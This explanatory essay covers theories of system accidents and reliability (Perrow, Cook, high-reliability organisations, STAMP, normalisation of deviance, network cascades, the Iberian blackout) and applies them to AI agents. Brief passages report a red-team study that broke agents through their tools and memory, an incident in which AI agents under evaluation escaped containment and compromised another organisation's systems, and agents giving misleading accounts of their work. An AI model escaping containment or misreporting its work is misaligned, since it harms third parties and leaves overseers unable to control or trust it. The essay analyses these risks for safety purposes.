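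The fourth and fifth steps describe a dilemma about who should decide. Only people close to the equipment are likely to notice that several small faults have combined into something new, so they need freedom to depart from the rules. But in a tightly coupled plant, one operator's improvised fix can upset another part within seconds, and only people at the top can see the whole plant. The operators at Three Mile Island followed a central rule that was wrong for their situation. If they had been free to ignore it, they might have saved the core, but ignoring it in a different accident might have burst a pipe.

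The fifth step, that nothing is both centralised and decentralised, is the most disputed, because an organisation might centralise some decisions and leave others to people on the spot. High-reliability theorists, who study organisations with unusually few accidents, believe this is possible, and the engineer Nancy Leveson is also more optimistic than Perrow about safe management.

Even if all five steps are right, the claim that accidents are inevitable needs a timescale. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites an objection from Shrivastava and colleagues that an accident may be inevitable only over a period much longer than the system's life. But small risks add up across many plants, as they do across the FAA's many routers, so Perrow's conclusion is much more plausible for a large industry than for a single plant.

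### Safety devices as a source of accidents

Perrow argued that adding safeguards also adds complexity. The misleading valve light at Three Mile Island was a safeguard, and so was a backup cooling system that the staff would not use during the accident because they thought it might leak. A Babcock and Wilcox official was reluctant even to recommend a gauge for the water level in the core, saying it would increase other problems.

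Piccard recounts another of Perrow's examples, the Fermi reactor near Detroit. A safety committee had insisted on adding pieces of zirconium sheet metal, which did not appear on the blueprints. One came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel melted. Perrow classed this as a component-failure accident, but it shows how a safety device can create a new way for the system to fail.

A safety device can contribute to an accident in several ways. It can jam when needed after years without use. It can connect parts that were previously separate, as when overheating in one place triggers automatic cooling somewhere else. It can also hide a fault by correcting for it, as Bainbridge noted.

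This does not show that safeguards do more harm than good overall. The containment building was also a safeguard, and it prevented a much worse disaster. The argument applies mainly to active devices, such as sensors and automatic valves, because they can interact with the rest of a plant in many more ways than a thick wall can.

### What Cook adds

Perrow mostly studied accidents, while Richard Cook, a doctor at the University of Chicago, paid more attention to how complex systems keep working. His *How Complex Systems Fail* (2000) is a short treatise of 18 numbered claims, based on experience in medicine and other hazardous fields.

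Cook's central claim is that complex systems always contain faults, each too small to cause an accident by itself. Removing all of them would cost too much, and they keep changing as people replace equipment and reorganise work. A hospital or power grid is therefore always partly broken, and it works because it has spare capacity and its staff keep adapting. For instance, they move resources to where they expect trouble and prepare ways to retreat if something goes wrong. Cook argues that people create safety from moment to moment through this work.

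If faults are always present, investigators will find some after any accident, whether or not those faults contributed to it. Staff at Three Mile Island testified that in a plant with so many valves, they expected to find one or two in the wrong position at times. To learn whether a fault contributes to accidents, investigators would also have to look for it in plants that had no accidents, and Perrow complains that nobody does this.

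Once people know an accident happened, the signs that pointed to it look more obvious than they were, and the operators' choices look careless. Cook considers this hindsight bias the main obstacle to investigating accidents. He adds that every decision operators make is a gamble, including those that turn out well, which people rarely investigate.

Cook also rejects the search for a root cause. He argues that an accident requires several faults together, so singling one out reflects a social need to assign blame. The resulting remedies tend to target an exact sequence of events that is unlikely to happen again, and to add rules and equipment that make the system more complex and more tightly coupled.

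Cook's claim that no single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe goes too far. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes a rail collision at Åsta that is close to a counterexample. A signal fault or a driver's mistake was enough to put two trains on the same single track, because the line had no automatic braking to stop a train that passed a red signal. The missing brakes could be called a second fault, but by that standard almost any accident has several. Even when an accident has many contributors, some are far cheaper to fix than others. Installing automatic brakes on that line would have been a good idea whether or not their absence was "the" cause.

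### Can anyone test the theory?

Predicting accidents with Perrow's chart requires placing a system on it before anything goes wrong. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, made some progress on measuring complexity in advance. He modelled the requirements of a computer system as a network, calculated 15 measures of its complexity, and had 32 people run simulations of the system. Five of the measures correlated with the users' perceptions, and users found the system less predictable and harder to observe as complexity rose. This shows that complexity is partly measurable, but because the study compared the measures with users' perceptions of a simulation, it leaves open whether they predict accidents.

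Frederick Wolf tested normal accident theory against real accidents at oil refineries. There had been very few tests of the theory in the 17 years between Perrow's book and Wolf's *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and judged their reliability by how often they accidentally released hazardous substances. It found a statistically significant relationship between reliability and a refinery's resources (p = 0.01). Wolf links scarce resources to tight coupling, since a plant without spare staff, money or equipment has less slack. On this view, managers can tighten a plant's coupling by cutting its budget, even if the manufacturing process stays the same.

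Perrow welcomed Wolf's research as support for his theory. But the result on resources also fits a simpler explanation, that underfunded refineries have more accidents of every kind. Counting releases mixes normal accidents with ordinary leaks, which Perrow expects to be much more common. A better test would separate the two and check whether complexity and coupling predict normal accidents in particular.

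A system's place on the chart can also change during an emergency. SINTEF describes a gas blow-out at Snorre A, a Norwegian offshore platform. The planners had thought the well somewhat complex but the job fairly routine. Once gas was rising through the sea around the platform, the crew needed the main power supply to pump heavy mud into the well, but they had shut it down because it might ignite the gas. A ship could not bring more mud because it might also ignite the gas. Anyone who had rated the platform the day before would probably have missed these connections.

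The theory is also hard to refute. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that no accident-free record can rule out a future normal accident. Whether an accident counts as normal also depends on who has to be surprised by it. Three Mile Island easily qualifies if the operators' confusion is enough, but probably doesn't if the sequence has to be one that no engineer anywhere could have foreseen. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the concepts are ill-defined and that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents.

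Perrow concedes much of the second point. In *Accidents, Normal* he writes that the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not true system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. This seriously limits a theory that people often use to explain famous disasters. It also makes Chernobyl weak evidence for Perrow's explanation, although some writers treat it as a confirmation of his warnings.

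A weaker version of the premise that some failures will always escape foresight is still defensible. Large accidents keep happening even when people could have prevented them, and Perrow blames pressure to produce, investigations that protect powerful interests, and costs that fall on the public. These are good reasons to expect more accidents, but better rules and incentives could address them, so they do not show that accidents are inevitable.

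Perrow's later work gives even less support to the idea that a normal accident would be global. He notes that a catastrophe needs many conditions to coincide. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases from American plants in 20 years with the same potential to kill, but the other conditions, such as wind blowing towards a crowded area, were absent. Many computers failed to handle the change to the year 2000, but their failures stayed isolated, which reassured Perrow that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. He suggested that his theory suits single systems, such as a nuclear plant, and that the links between such systems may be loose. Some of those links may have become tighter since 2000.

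### Where AI belongs on the chart

*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) classed the AI of the time as complex but loosely coupled, and predicted that future AI would be complex and tightly coupled. Its main example of complexity was machine translation. Older systems worked in separate steps, and engineers could check the output of each. A modern neural network translates in a single step, so there are no intermediate outputs to check, and nobody can reliably predict its output for a new input. Coupling was still loose because few products connected one model to another.

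They also added two properties to Perrow's. The first is availability. Anyone can download a model, whereas few groups can build a reactor, so failures could start in many more places. The second is incompleteness, which means AI systems work only up to some level of accuracy, and often less well on unfamiliar data.

Their case for complexity is convincing, but the 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) they cite for the language model GPT-3 don't establish it, because a system can have a huge number of parts and still be linear. Their examples of harm are also mostly component failures. In one, police arrested a man after a program translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The arrest resulted from people trusting a single wrong output, rather than from an unforeseen interaction among several failures.

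The judgement that AI is loosely coupled is now out of date for many systems. Language models increasingly work as agents that can run code, send email and change files. They also interact with one another. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks.

The same paper describes a two-week experiment in which 20 researchers tried to break a group of agents. The agents had email accounts, persistent storage, a shared chat server and deep access to a computer system. The paper presents 11 case studies and attributes the exploited weaknesses to the agents' tools, their memory across sessions, their contact with many parties and their authority to act for others. Because the participants were looking for failures, the study shows what can go wrong but not how often it would in ordinary use.

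These features place agents firmly on the complex side of the chart. Memory connects conversations that would otherwise be separate, so a mistake in one can affect another person's request days later. An agent that takes messages from many people and programs has many possible interactions, few of which anyone planned. Its operators often depend on indirect information, such as the agent's own account of its work. Williams and Yampolskiy warn that an AI system can be harder to fix when it gives a misleading explanation of a fault than when it reports only that something is wrong. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled operators in a similar way.

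Coupling is harder to judge, because agents are loosely coupled by some of Perrow's criteria and tightly coupled by others. They can usually try another method or change the order of their steps, and a person or a different model can often take over. But they act quickly and can take irreversible actions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) emphasises that the effects of autonomous decisions compound. Whether that matters depends on whether someone can catch an error before it does damage.

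Agents therefore don't all belong in one place on the chart. An agent that drafts code for an engineer to review is complex but loosely coupled, like a university. An agent that can change a live payment system without approval, and whose output goes straight to other agents, is structurally closer to a nuclear plant, though it could usually do less harm. The most important features are whether an agent's actions can be reversed, whether there is time to check them, and whether other systems act on its output automatically.

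Making each agent more reliable may not be enough. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) hypothesizes that even perfectly aligned models could fail together once they interact, which fits Cook's view that safety belongs to whole systems. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that errors can grow when agents are "too close and too similar". In Perrow's terms, closeness concerns coupling, while similarity is a shared weakness, which he counts as a source of complexity. Putting more time between agents would help with closeness but not with similarity.

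Bianchi and colleagues suggest loosening the coupling with a confirmation screen, which requires a person to approve an action before the system carries it out. This could work well for a few important actions, such as deleting a database, but would work less well for thousands of small ones because of automation bias. An approval step between every pair of agents would also remove much of the speed that makes the agents worth using.

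## Can good organisation prevent normal accidents?

Perrow ends his case for inevitable accidents by claiming that no organisation can fully combine central control with freedom for the people on the spot. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to do both.

### High-reliability theory

The group included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. They had noticed that some hazardous organisations did far better than expected, and they chose three to observe: US air traffic control, the electricity operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and flight operations on two Navy aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations. Bourrier (2011) explains in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* that they meant the term only for organisations from which society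 demands failure-free work.

Aircraft carriers are the most surprising case. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes jets landing on and taking off from one short, moving runway, close to fuel and live bombs. Much of the crew is young and inexperienced, and almost all of it turns over about every 40 months.

The aircraft carrier has a steep hierarchy, but flight operations don't follow it closely. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must halt flights on seeing a danger, without asking anyone, and officers do not punish a wrong call. Officers from different units settle most of the next day's flying by argument and negotiation, and appeal to a superior only when they can't agree. The Navy therefore keeps central command for some decisions and leaves others to the people closest to the problem, a combination Perrow thought no organisation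 could fully achieve.

The crew also check one another constantly. Before each landing, separate teams adjust by hand the four engines that control the arresting cables, to suit the incoming aircraft. Setting them for a heavier aircraft can pull out the tailhook, and setting them for a lighter one can let the aircraft roll off the deck into the sea. Up to a dozen people around the ship listen in as the teams do this, ready to react to anything unexpected. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had made 250,000 arrested landings, which took about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. For the whole fleet, Rochlin and colleagues estimated about one serious uncorrected error per million settings.

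They gave much of the credit to training, which never stops because the crew keeps changing. When the Navy cut one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the risks to people and equipment rose visibly.

*High reliability organizations* explains five principles that Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later offered managers. The principles are to look for weak signals of failure, distrust simple explanations, stay close to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and defer to expertise over rank. NASA broke the second principle before it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Senior managers dismissed evidence that foam had struck the shuttle during lift-off, because debris had struck many earlier flights.

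The theory's main weakness is how the researchers chose their cases. They picked organisations with good records and then looked at what those organisations did, so they could not tell whether others had done the same things and failed. Perrow also suspected them of "going native", getting too close to the people they studied. They defined high-reliability organisations narrowly and never included NASA, so NASA's disasters don't count against the theory, but the theory also offers little assurance to organisations outside the category.

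The ground stop of November 2026 illustrates another limit. Air traffic control was one of the three original cases, and controllers landed every aircraft safely that day, but the network they relied on failed. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the original research covered subunits, which did not necessarily represent the larger organisations. A study of how controllers work would have revealed little about how a contractor installs routers.

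Organisation clearly makes some difference. Bourrier studied four nuclear power plants and found that workers often improvised around the rules at some but rarely at others. Bourrier traced this difference to how the plants were organised. Perrow's chart cannot explain it, because it puts every nuclear plant in the same place.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of US nuclear weapons. These weapons were a hard test for Perrow's theory because the military had money, discipline and an obvious reason to put safety first, and no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. Sagan's cases included the Cuban missile crisis, the early-warning organisation NORAD and the crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule in Greenland.

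Sagan found many close calls in formerly classified archives. Lost bombers carrying nuclear weapons had flown into the Soviet warning net, Air Force officers had tampered with missiles so they could launch them without orders, and an unstable pilot had deliberately turned on both arming switches for the bombs on his aircraft. During the Cuban missile crisis, false warnings led some pilots and radar operators to believe that the United States was under nuclear attack.

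One episode from the crisis involved no malfunction. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes Sagan's account of an Atlas missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The missile was due for a test flight, and it kept its test vehicle while crews fitted nuclear warheads to the missiles around it. The base launched it over the Pacific at 4 a.m. on 26 October 1962. The test had been approved before the crisis, and nobody had cancelled it. Leaders in Washington, who were watching the Soviet missiles in Cuba, did not know about the launch. The Soviet Union had no early-warning satellite in orbit that could have detected the launch.

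*Limits of safety*, a conference abstract of the research, attributes the limits of safety to three conditions. The first is complexity, which often causes extra safety devices to share a hidden weakness. The second is tight coupling. The third is that members of the organisation have their own interests, which limit what it learns from accidents and near-accidents.

Perrow welcomed the book, writing that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". La Porte denied that his group's research competed with Perrow's. He saw it as a continuation of Perrow's work, but Perrow disagreed.

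The close calls fit either theory, because an optimist can attribute the safe outcomes to the safeguards and a pessimist can attribute them to luck. As with the FAA's 68 trouble-free router installations, the run of good outcomes is too short to settle the question. Even if each of 20 close calls had a 14 per cent chance of ending in disaster, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that all of them ended safely.

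Sagan's evidence about learning is more damaging to high-reliability theory. The theory depends on people reporting near misses and learning from them, but Sagan found political manoeuvring and even cover-ups. B-52s crashed with thermonuclear weapons aboard, and the official histories omitted the crashes. Such omissions are a serious problem whether luck or good design prevented a worse outcome.

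### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), argue that Perrow and the Berkeley group both frame the question wrongly. Perrow rated whole industries, although engineers can design two plants in the same industry with very different amounts of coupling. The Berkeley group accepted that air traffic control was tightly coupled and admired its record. That record can't show that good organisation overcomes tight coupling, since the system is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes.

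The sailor's power to halt flights also depends on unusual conditions. The sailor can only make the system safer by stopping flights, and the airspace around a carrier is usually fairly empty. At a busy airport, a pilot who sees danger and breaks off a landing is also making the safe choice, but some have then come too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot can't see enough of the system to prevent this, so the airport has to change its procedures or its runways.

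The deeper objection is that both camps confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while poisoning its neighbours, and a plant that never opens is safe even though it produces nothing.

An accident can happen even when every part works. Investigators attributed the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander to spurious signals from the sensors on its landing legs. Engineers knew the sensors would produce these signals as the legs unfolded during the descent. The software treated them as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early, so the spacecraft crashed. More reliable legs or software would not have helped, because the mistake was in how the designers had fitted them together.

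Leveson's model of accidents, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A hierarchy of controllers, from software and operators up to managers, regulators and legislators, must enforce constraints that keep a system out of danger, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Each controller acts on a model of what is happening below it and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. Accidents happen when the hierarchy fails to enforce a constraint, often because a controller's model is wrong. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators believed that an open valve was closed.

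Engineers use a related method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to look for such problems in advance. They list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them, then draw a diagram of who or what controls what. Next they ask how each control action could be unsafe, and finally what could cause a controller to behave unsafely. The table shows the third step for one action by the Mars lander's software, firing the descent engines.

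| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it when needed | The engines never fire, and the lander hits the ground at high speed |
| The controller takes it when it does harm | The engines fire after touchdown and tip the lander over |
| The controller takes it too early or too late | The engines fire too late to slow the lander enough |
| The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long | The engines stop while the lander is still well above the ground |

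The last row describes the accident. To find out what could make the software stop the engines too soon, an engineer would ask what besides landing could produce the touchdown signal. The engineer could then require the software to ignore the signal from the legs until another instrument shows that the ground is close.

The method partly answers Perrow's point that a plant has too many combinations of parts to check, because engineers can instead ask four questions about each of a few hundred control actions. It still depends on people thinking of the right hazards, and it will miss an interaction if the diagram leaves out the connection behind it.

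Leveson and colleagues report using STAMP on the Space Shuttle programme, missile defence and outpatient surgery. Their analysis of NASA's plans to return to the Moon found that trying to speed up development would improve the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because rushed work has to be redone, and would make the design much less safe. These examples suggest that the approach is practical, but they don't show that organisations using it have fewer accidents. That would require a comparison with similar organisations that don't use it.

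The distinction between reliability and safety applies to AI. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, point out that benchmark scores describe a model, which is only one component of the system people use. They cite software that American healthcare providers used to choose high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers had worried about bias, but they used the cost of a patient's past care as a measure of medical need. Black patients spend far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the software underestimated their needs. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved the problem.

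### Normalisation of deviance

A safe system can gradually become dangerous while everyone follows procedure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people come to accept a breach of a safety standard as normal because it keeps happening without disaster. She developed the idea by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

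Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had found erosion in these seals after earlier flights and had openly documented it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how each safe flight made the erosion look more acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the seals could fail in the freezing temperatures forecast for the morning. By then, schedule pressure had reversed the burden of proof, so engineers had to show that a launch was unsafe rather than that it was safe, and their objections were not enough.

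Each joint also had a backup O-ring, which made managers overconfident. The failure of the first seal caused the second to fail.

According to Vaughan, the people who approved the launch believed it was safe. If she is right, harsher punishment for breaking rules would probably not have stopped them, because they did not think they were breaking any.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. To compete with a new Airbus, Boeing had put larger engines on an old design and added software called MCAS to compensate for the change in handling. Boeing first intended MCAS to act only in rare situations when the nose was pitched steeply upward. It then expanded the software's authority and made it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. On both flights the sensor gave faulty data, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

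Outside checks were weak. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the FAA, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing also argued that the system's success on a military tanker was enough evidence of safety, although the MAX version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots.

Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance fits Challenger better than the 737 MAX. NASA saw damaged seals flight after flight and got used to them. At Boeing the drift happened mostly during design and certification, before the company had any harmless in-service malfunctions to get used to.

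Barkett and colleagues, writing in September 2026, argue that companies developing AI are structurally inclined to drift in a similar way. They point to competition to release first, and to a habit of treating good benchmark results and uneventful past releases as evidence that the next model is safe. Warnings may not reach the people who decide on releases, and several safety researchers have left companies saying that products came before safety. Developers also write and enforce many of their own safety policies, much as Boeing helped to certify its own aircraft. Their most concrete example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another organisation's live systems.

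This evidence shows that the conditions for drift are present, but not that drift is happening. Barkett and colleagues concede that resignations and revised policies would also be expected of companies learning under difficult conditions. The July incident was a serious containment failure. To be a case of normalisation, it would have to follow smaller escapes that OpenAI had noticed and stopped worrying about, and the paper reports no such escapes.

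Its case studies are all disasters, the opposite problem from the Berkeley group's, so they can't show how often companies with the same pressures avoid one. The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in all five industries it examined, including aviation and nuclear power. But if the dynamics exist even in industries where disasters are rare, finding them at an AI company is a weak reason to predict a disaster there.

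The paper proposes a useful test, in which researchers would compare successive versions of companies' safety policies with the events that came before each change. It would suggest normalisation if companies mostly relax their rules after a competitor's release, and learning if changes mostly follow new information about safety. Meanwhile, companies could follow the paper's recommendation to require positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release. This would place the burden of proof on those who want to release, as NASA did before reversing it.

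### Which organisations can be highly reliable?

Leveson and colleagues argue that the celebrated organisations had advantages that most others lack, including stable technology that their staff understood almost completely. Aircraft carriers changed in only a few major ways over nearly 75 years, the largest being the arrival of jets. Rochlin and colleagues call the carrier an unstable environment, but much of the instability they describe is in the crew. Experienced petty officers could teach newcomers because most of what they had learned still applied.

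AI companies do not have this advantage, because their models change much faster than carriers did and nobody understands a model nearly as well as a petty officer understands arresting gear. A lesson about one model may not apply to the next. A firm that uses AI but doesn't develop it can do better by giving a model a narrow task and keeping the same version for a long time. This works only if the supplier continues to offer that version, and even then staff may not know why the model makes a particular mistake.

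Fast feedback also helped. During heavy flight operations, a carrier's crew might set the arresting engines 600 to 1,000 times in a day, and a bad error would be obvious within seconds. AI companies get quick feedback on common, visible mistakes because so many people use their products. They get much less feedback on harms that are rare, delayed or hard to see, such as the sepsis cases that a widely used model missed without doctors noticing. Firms that use AI can fill part of this gap by checking its decisions against what happened later.

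The last advantage was the freedom to put safety before output. In peacetime a carrier can cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence, but in a war it may not be able to. The Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which exists to stop submarines from flooding, is perhaps the best example of safety coming first. In the 45 years before Leveson and colleagues wrote, the Navy lost no submarine in the programme to hull failure. The programme has a narrow goal that rarely conflicts with the submarine's mission, and the Navy has no competitors that could put it out of business.

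An AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival, so it would struggle to put safety first in general. It could still run a programme like SUBSAFE for a few specific hazards. Model theft is a good candidate, since preventing it protects both the public and the company's property. Containing models during tests is harder, because strict isolation can slow research.

Firms that use AI vary more. A bank could require human approval for unusual payments and accept some delay, while a hospital often has to weigh the danger of a wrong answer against that of a late one. Many firms could copy the carrier's simplest rule and let any employee switch an AI system off without permission. That works if stopping is safe and the staff can still do the job. If they have lost the skill, or the firm has cut the jobs, switching the system off creates a new emergency.

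## How failures spread

An employee who switches off a faulty system stops its errors from reaching anything else. If nobody does that in time, the errors can start a cascade, in which one part's failure causes the next. In a common-cause failure, by contrast, several parts fail together because they share a flaw.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose that a process works only if every one of its *n* steps works, and that the steps fail independently of one another. If step *i* fails with probability F*i*, then:

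P(process fails) = 1 − (1 − F1)(1 − F2) … (1 − F*n*)

If a process has 100 steps that each fail 1 per cent of the time, it succeeds with probability 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37 per cent. It therefore fails 63 per cent of the time, although each step looks reliable.

Real systems often do better because they check each step and repeat it if they find an error. If the check catches nine out of ten errors and the system repeats the step once, the failure rate of the whole process drops from 63 to about 10 per cent. This works only if the check can detect the error and repeating the step does no harm, such as making a payment twice.

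Real systems can also do worse, because the formula leaves out failures that cause other failures. Suppose each failure causes R more on average, and each of those does the same. If R is below 1, a single failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) failures in total, counting the first. The total is 2 if R is 0.5, 10 if R is 0.9 and 100 if R is 0.99. If R is above 1, the cascade can grow until no parts are left to fail. A small loss of slack therefore matters much more in a system where R is already close to 1 than in a loosely coupled one. In practice, R depends on which part fails and how busy the others are, and network scientists have built models that include these details.

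### Overload

Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, modelled failures that spread through overload. Their networks consist of nodes, such as power stations or internet routers, joined by links. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic by the shortest route, so a node's load is the number of shortest routes that pass through it. Each node can carry its initial load plus a margin, α:

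capacity = (1 + α) × initial load

When a node fails, its traffic moves to the next shortest routes. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity also fails, and the traffic moves again. The cascade ends when every remaining node can carry its load.

Suppose a city has six bridges, each carrying 1,000 cars an hour with room for 1,200, so the margin α is 0.2. If one closes, each of the other five takes 200 more cars an hour and reaches its capacity. If the city had started with only five bridges, each of the remaining four would have to take 250 more, which is 50 over capacity. If overloaded bridges close, as overloaded nodes do in the model, all four would close too.

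Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had far more links than the rest. Removing a random node usually did little damage. When each node could carry 20 per cent more than its normal load, removing one of the nodes with the highest load shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even when every node could carry twice its normal load, the main connected part of the network shrank by more than 20 per cent. A network in which every node had three links suffered no cascade, even with a margin of only 5 per cent.

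They also ran the model on a map of the western US power grid, with 4,941 nodes. Losing one high-load node left less than half of the grid connected, even when each node could carry double its normal load, but random losses did not set off large cascades. This is fairly reassuring about accidents, which are more likely than deliberate attacks to hit an unimportant node. But accidents are not completely random, and a busy node may be more likely to fail because engineers change it more often or run it closer to its limits.

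The effects can also appear far from the first failure. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) gives an example from a version of the model in which links fail instead of nodes. The links that overloaded were far from the one that broke, so an operator who watched only the area around the break would have missed them.

The model describes an actual power grid poorly in some respects. It sends electricity only along the shortest path, but in a real grid electricity divides among all the available paths. It also leaves out operators' ability to cut off some customers to save the rest, and it cannot represent repair because failed nodes never come back.

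### Two networks that need each other

Many networks depend on other networks. Power stations supply computers with electricity, for instance, and some of those computers control power stations. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) describes how losing one station could shut down servers, which would shut down more stations, until more than half of the system had no power.

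Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, worked out the mathematics of this loop. They considered two networks, A and B, with random links. Each node in A depends on one partner in B, and the partner depends on it in return. A node works only if its partner works and if it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network. The cascade then runs as follows:

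1. A random share of the nodes in A fails, along with their partners in B.
2. A breaks into pieces, and every node outside its main cluster fails.
3. The partners of those nodes fail, which breaks up B in the same way.
4. The new failures in B bring down more nodes in A, and the process repeats until nothing more fails.

Let *k* be the average number of links per node and *p* the share of nodes that survives the initial damage. A single network keeps a main cluster as long as *p* is above 1/*k*. For two coupled networks with the same *k*, the threshold is 2.4554/*k* (the paper's abstract misprints this as 2.445). If *k* is 4, a single network can lose 75 per cent of its nodes before it loses its main cluster, while the coupled pair collapses after losing about 39 per cent. The table shows the share of all nodes that still work after the cascade ends, calculated from the paper's equations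 for very large networks with *k* = 4.

| Nodes removed at random | Still working in a single network | Still working in each coupled network |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The single network declines gradually, while the coupled pair fails completely between 38 and 40 per cent. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of such models, also identifies this abrupt collapse as the main difference between isolated and interdependent networks.

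The collapse slows partway through before speeding up again, which could mislead anyone watching into thinking the network is settling down. If 40 per cent of the nodes fail at the start, 53 per cent still work after the first round of break-up, 43 per cent after the second and 39 per cent after the third. The losses then slow to between one and two percentage points a round, and 30 per cent of the nodes still work after the eighth. After that the losses speed up, and no nodes work after the fifteenth.

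A single network with a few large hubs, or nodes with many links, holds together well under random damage. Coupling two networks also reverses this result, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail with it. Buldyrev and colleagues found that coupled networks with hubs collapse after less damage than those without hubs, given the same average number of links.

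These results are about very large initial damage. Few accidents begin with the random loss of 39 per cent of a network, so the model is more informative about systems that have already lost much of their capacity. It also assumes total dependence, whereas a real router may have a battery that lasts for hours, and a power station outside the main cluster may still be able to supply nearby towns. We can therefore learn little about any real network from the exact thresholds, but the model shows that a system can look stable shortly before it fails completely.

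### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout* by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, it was the first blackout in continental Europe to involve a cascade of rising voltage and generator disconnections.

The cascade involved reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, regardless of the voltage. When such a plant cut its output, it absorbed less, and the voltage rose. Generators have protection that disconnects them if the voltage gets too high. Once disconnected, a generator stops absorbing reactive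 power, so the voltage rises further and the next generator disconnects.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the panel's report, describes how the loop started. In the half hour before the collapse, the grid had two episodes of oscillation, meaning unwanted swings in power and voltage. Operators damped them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. Soon after 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts and voltages began to climb.

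ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the timing of the main disconnections. The grid lost 355 megawatts of generation around Granada at 12:32:57, and 727 megawatts around Badajoz 19 seconds later. It lost another 928 megawatts within about two seconds. By 12:33:21, the ordinary lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

Several safeguards did not help. Shunt reactors can absorb reactive power, but operators had to connect them by hand, and only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use at 12:32. Spain also let the voltage on its main grid reach 435 kilovolts, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some disconnected earlier than the rules allowed.

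Automatic schemes then cut off customers, as designed. They were built for a shortage of generation, when cutting demand restores the balance. But EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) points out that cutting demand can make excess voltage worse. The Spanish utilities Iberdrola and Endesa paid EPRI, an American research institute, for the review. Both utilities have an interest in how people judge the grid operator, but the point about demand follows from the physics.

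Neither network model describes this event well. In Motter and Lai's model, surviving parts fail because they carry too much load, but in Spain lightly loaded lines were part of the problem because they tend to raise the voltage. A smaller Czech blackout on 4 July 2025 is much closer to that model. According to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), an overloaded line disconnected, which triggered the loss of an area's two remaining connections to the grid. The isolated area had too little generation for its demand and collapsed immediately.

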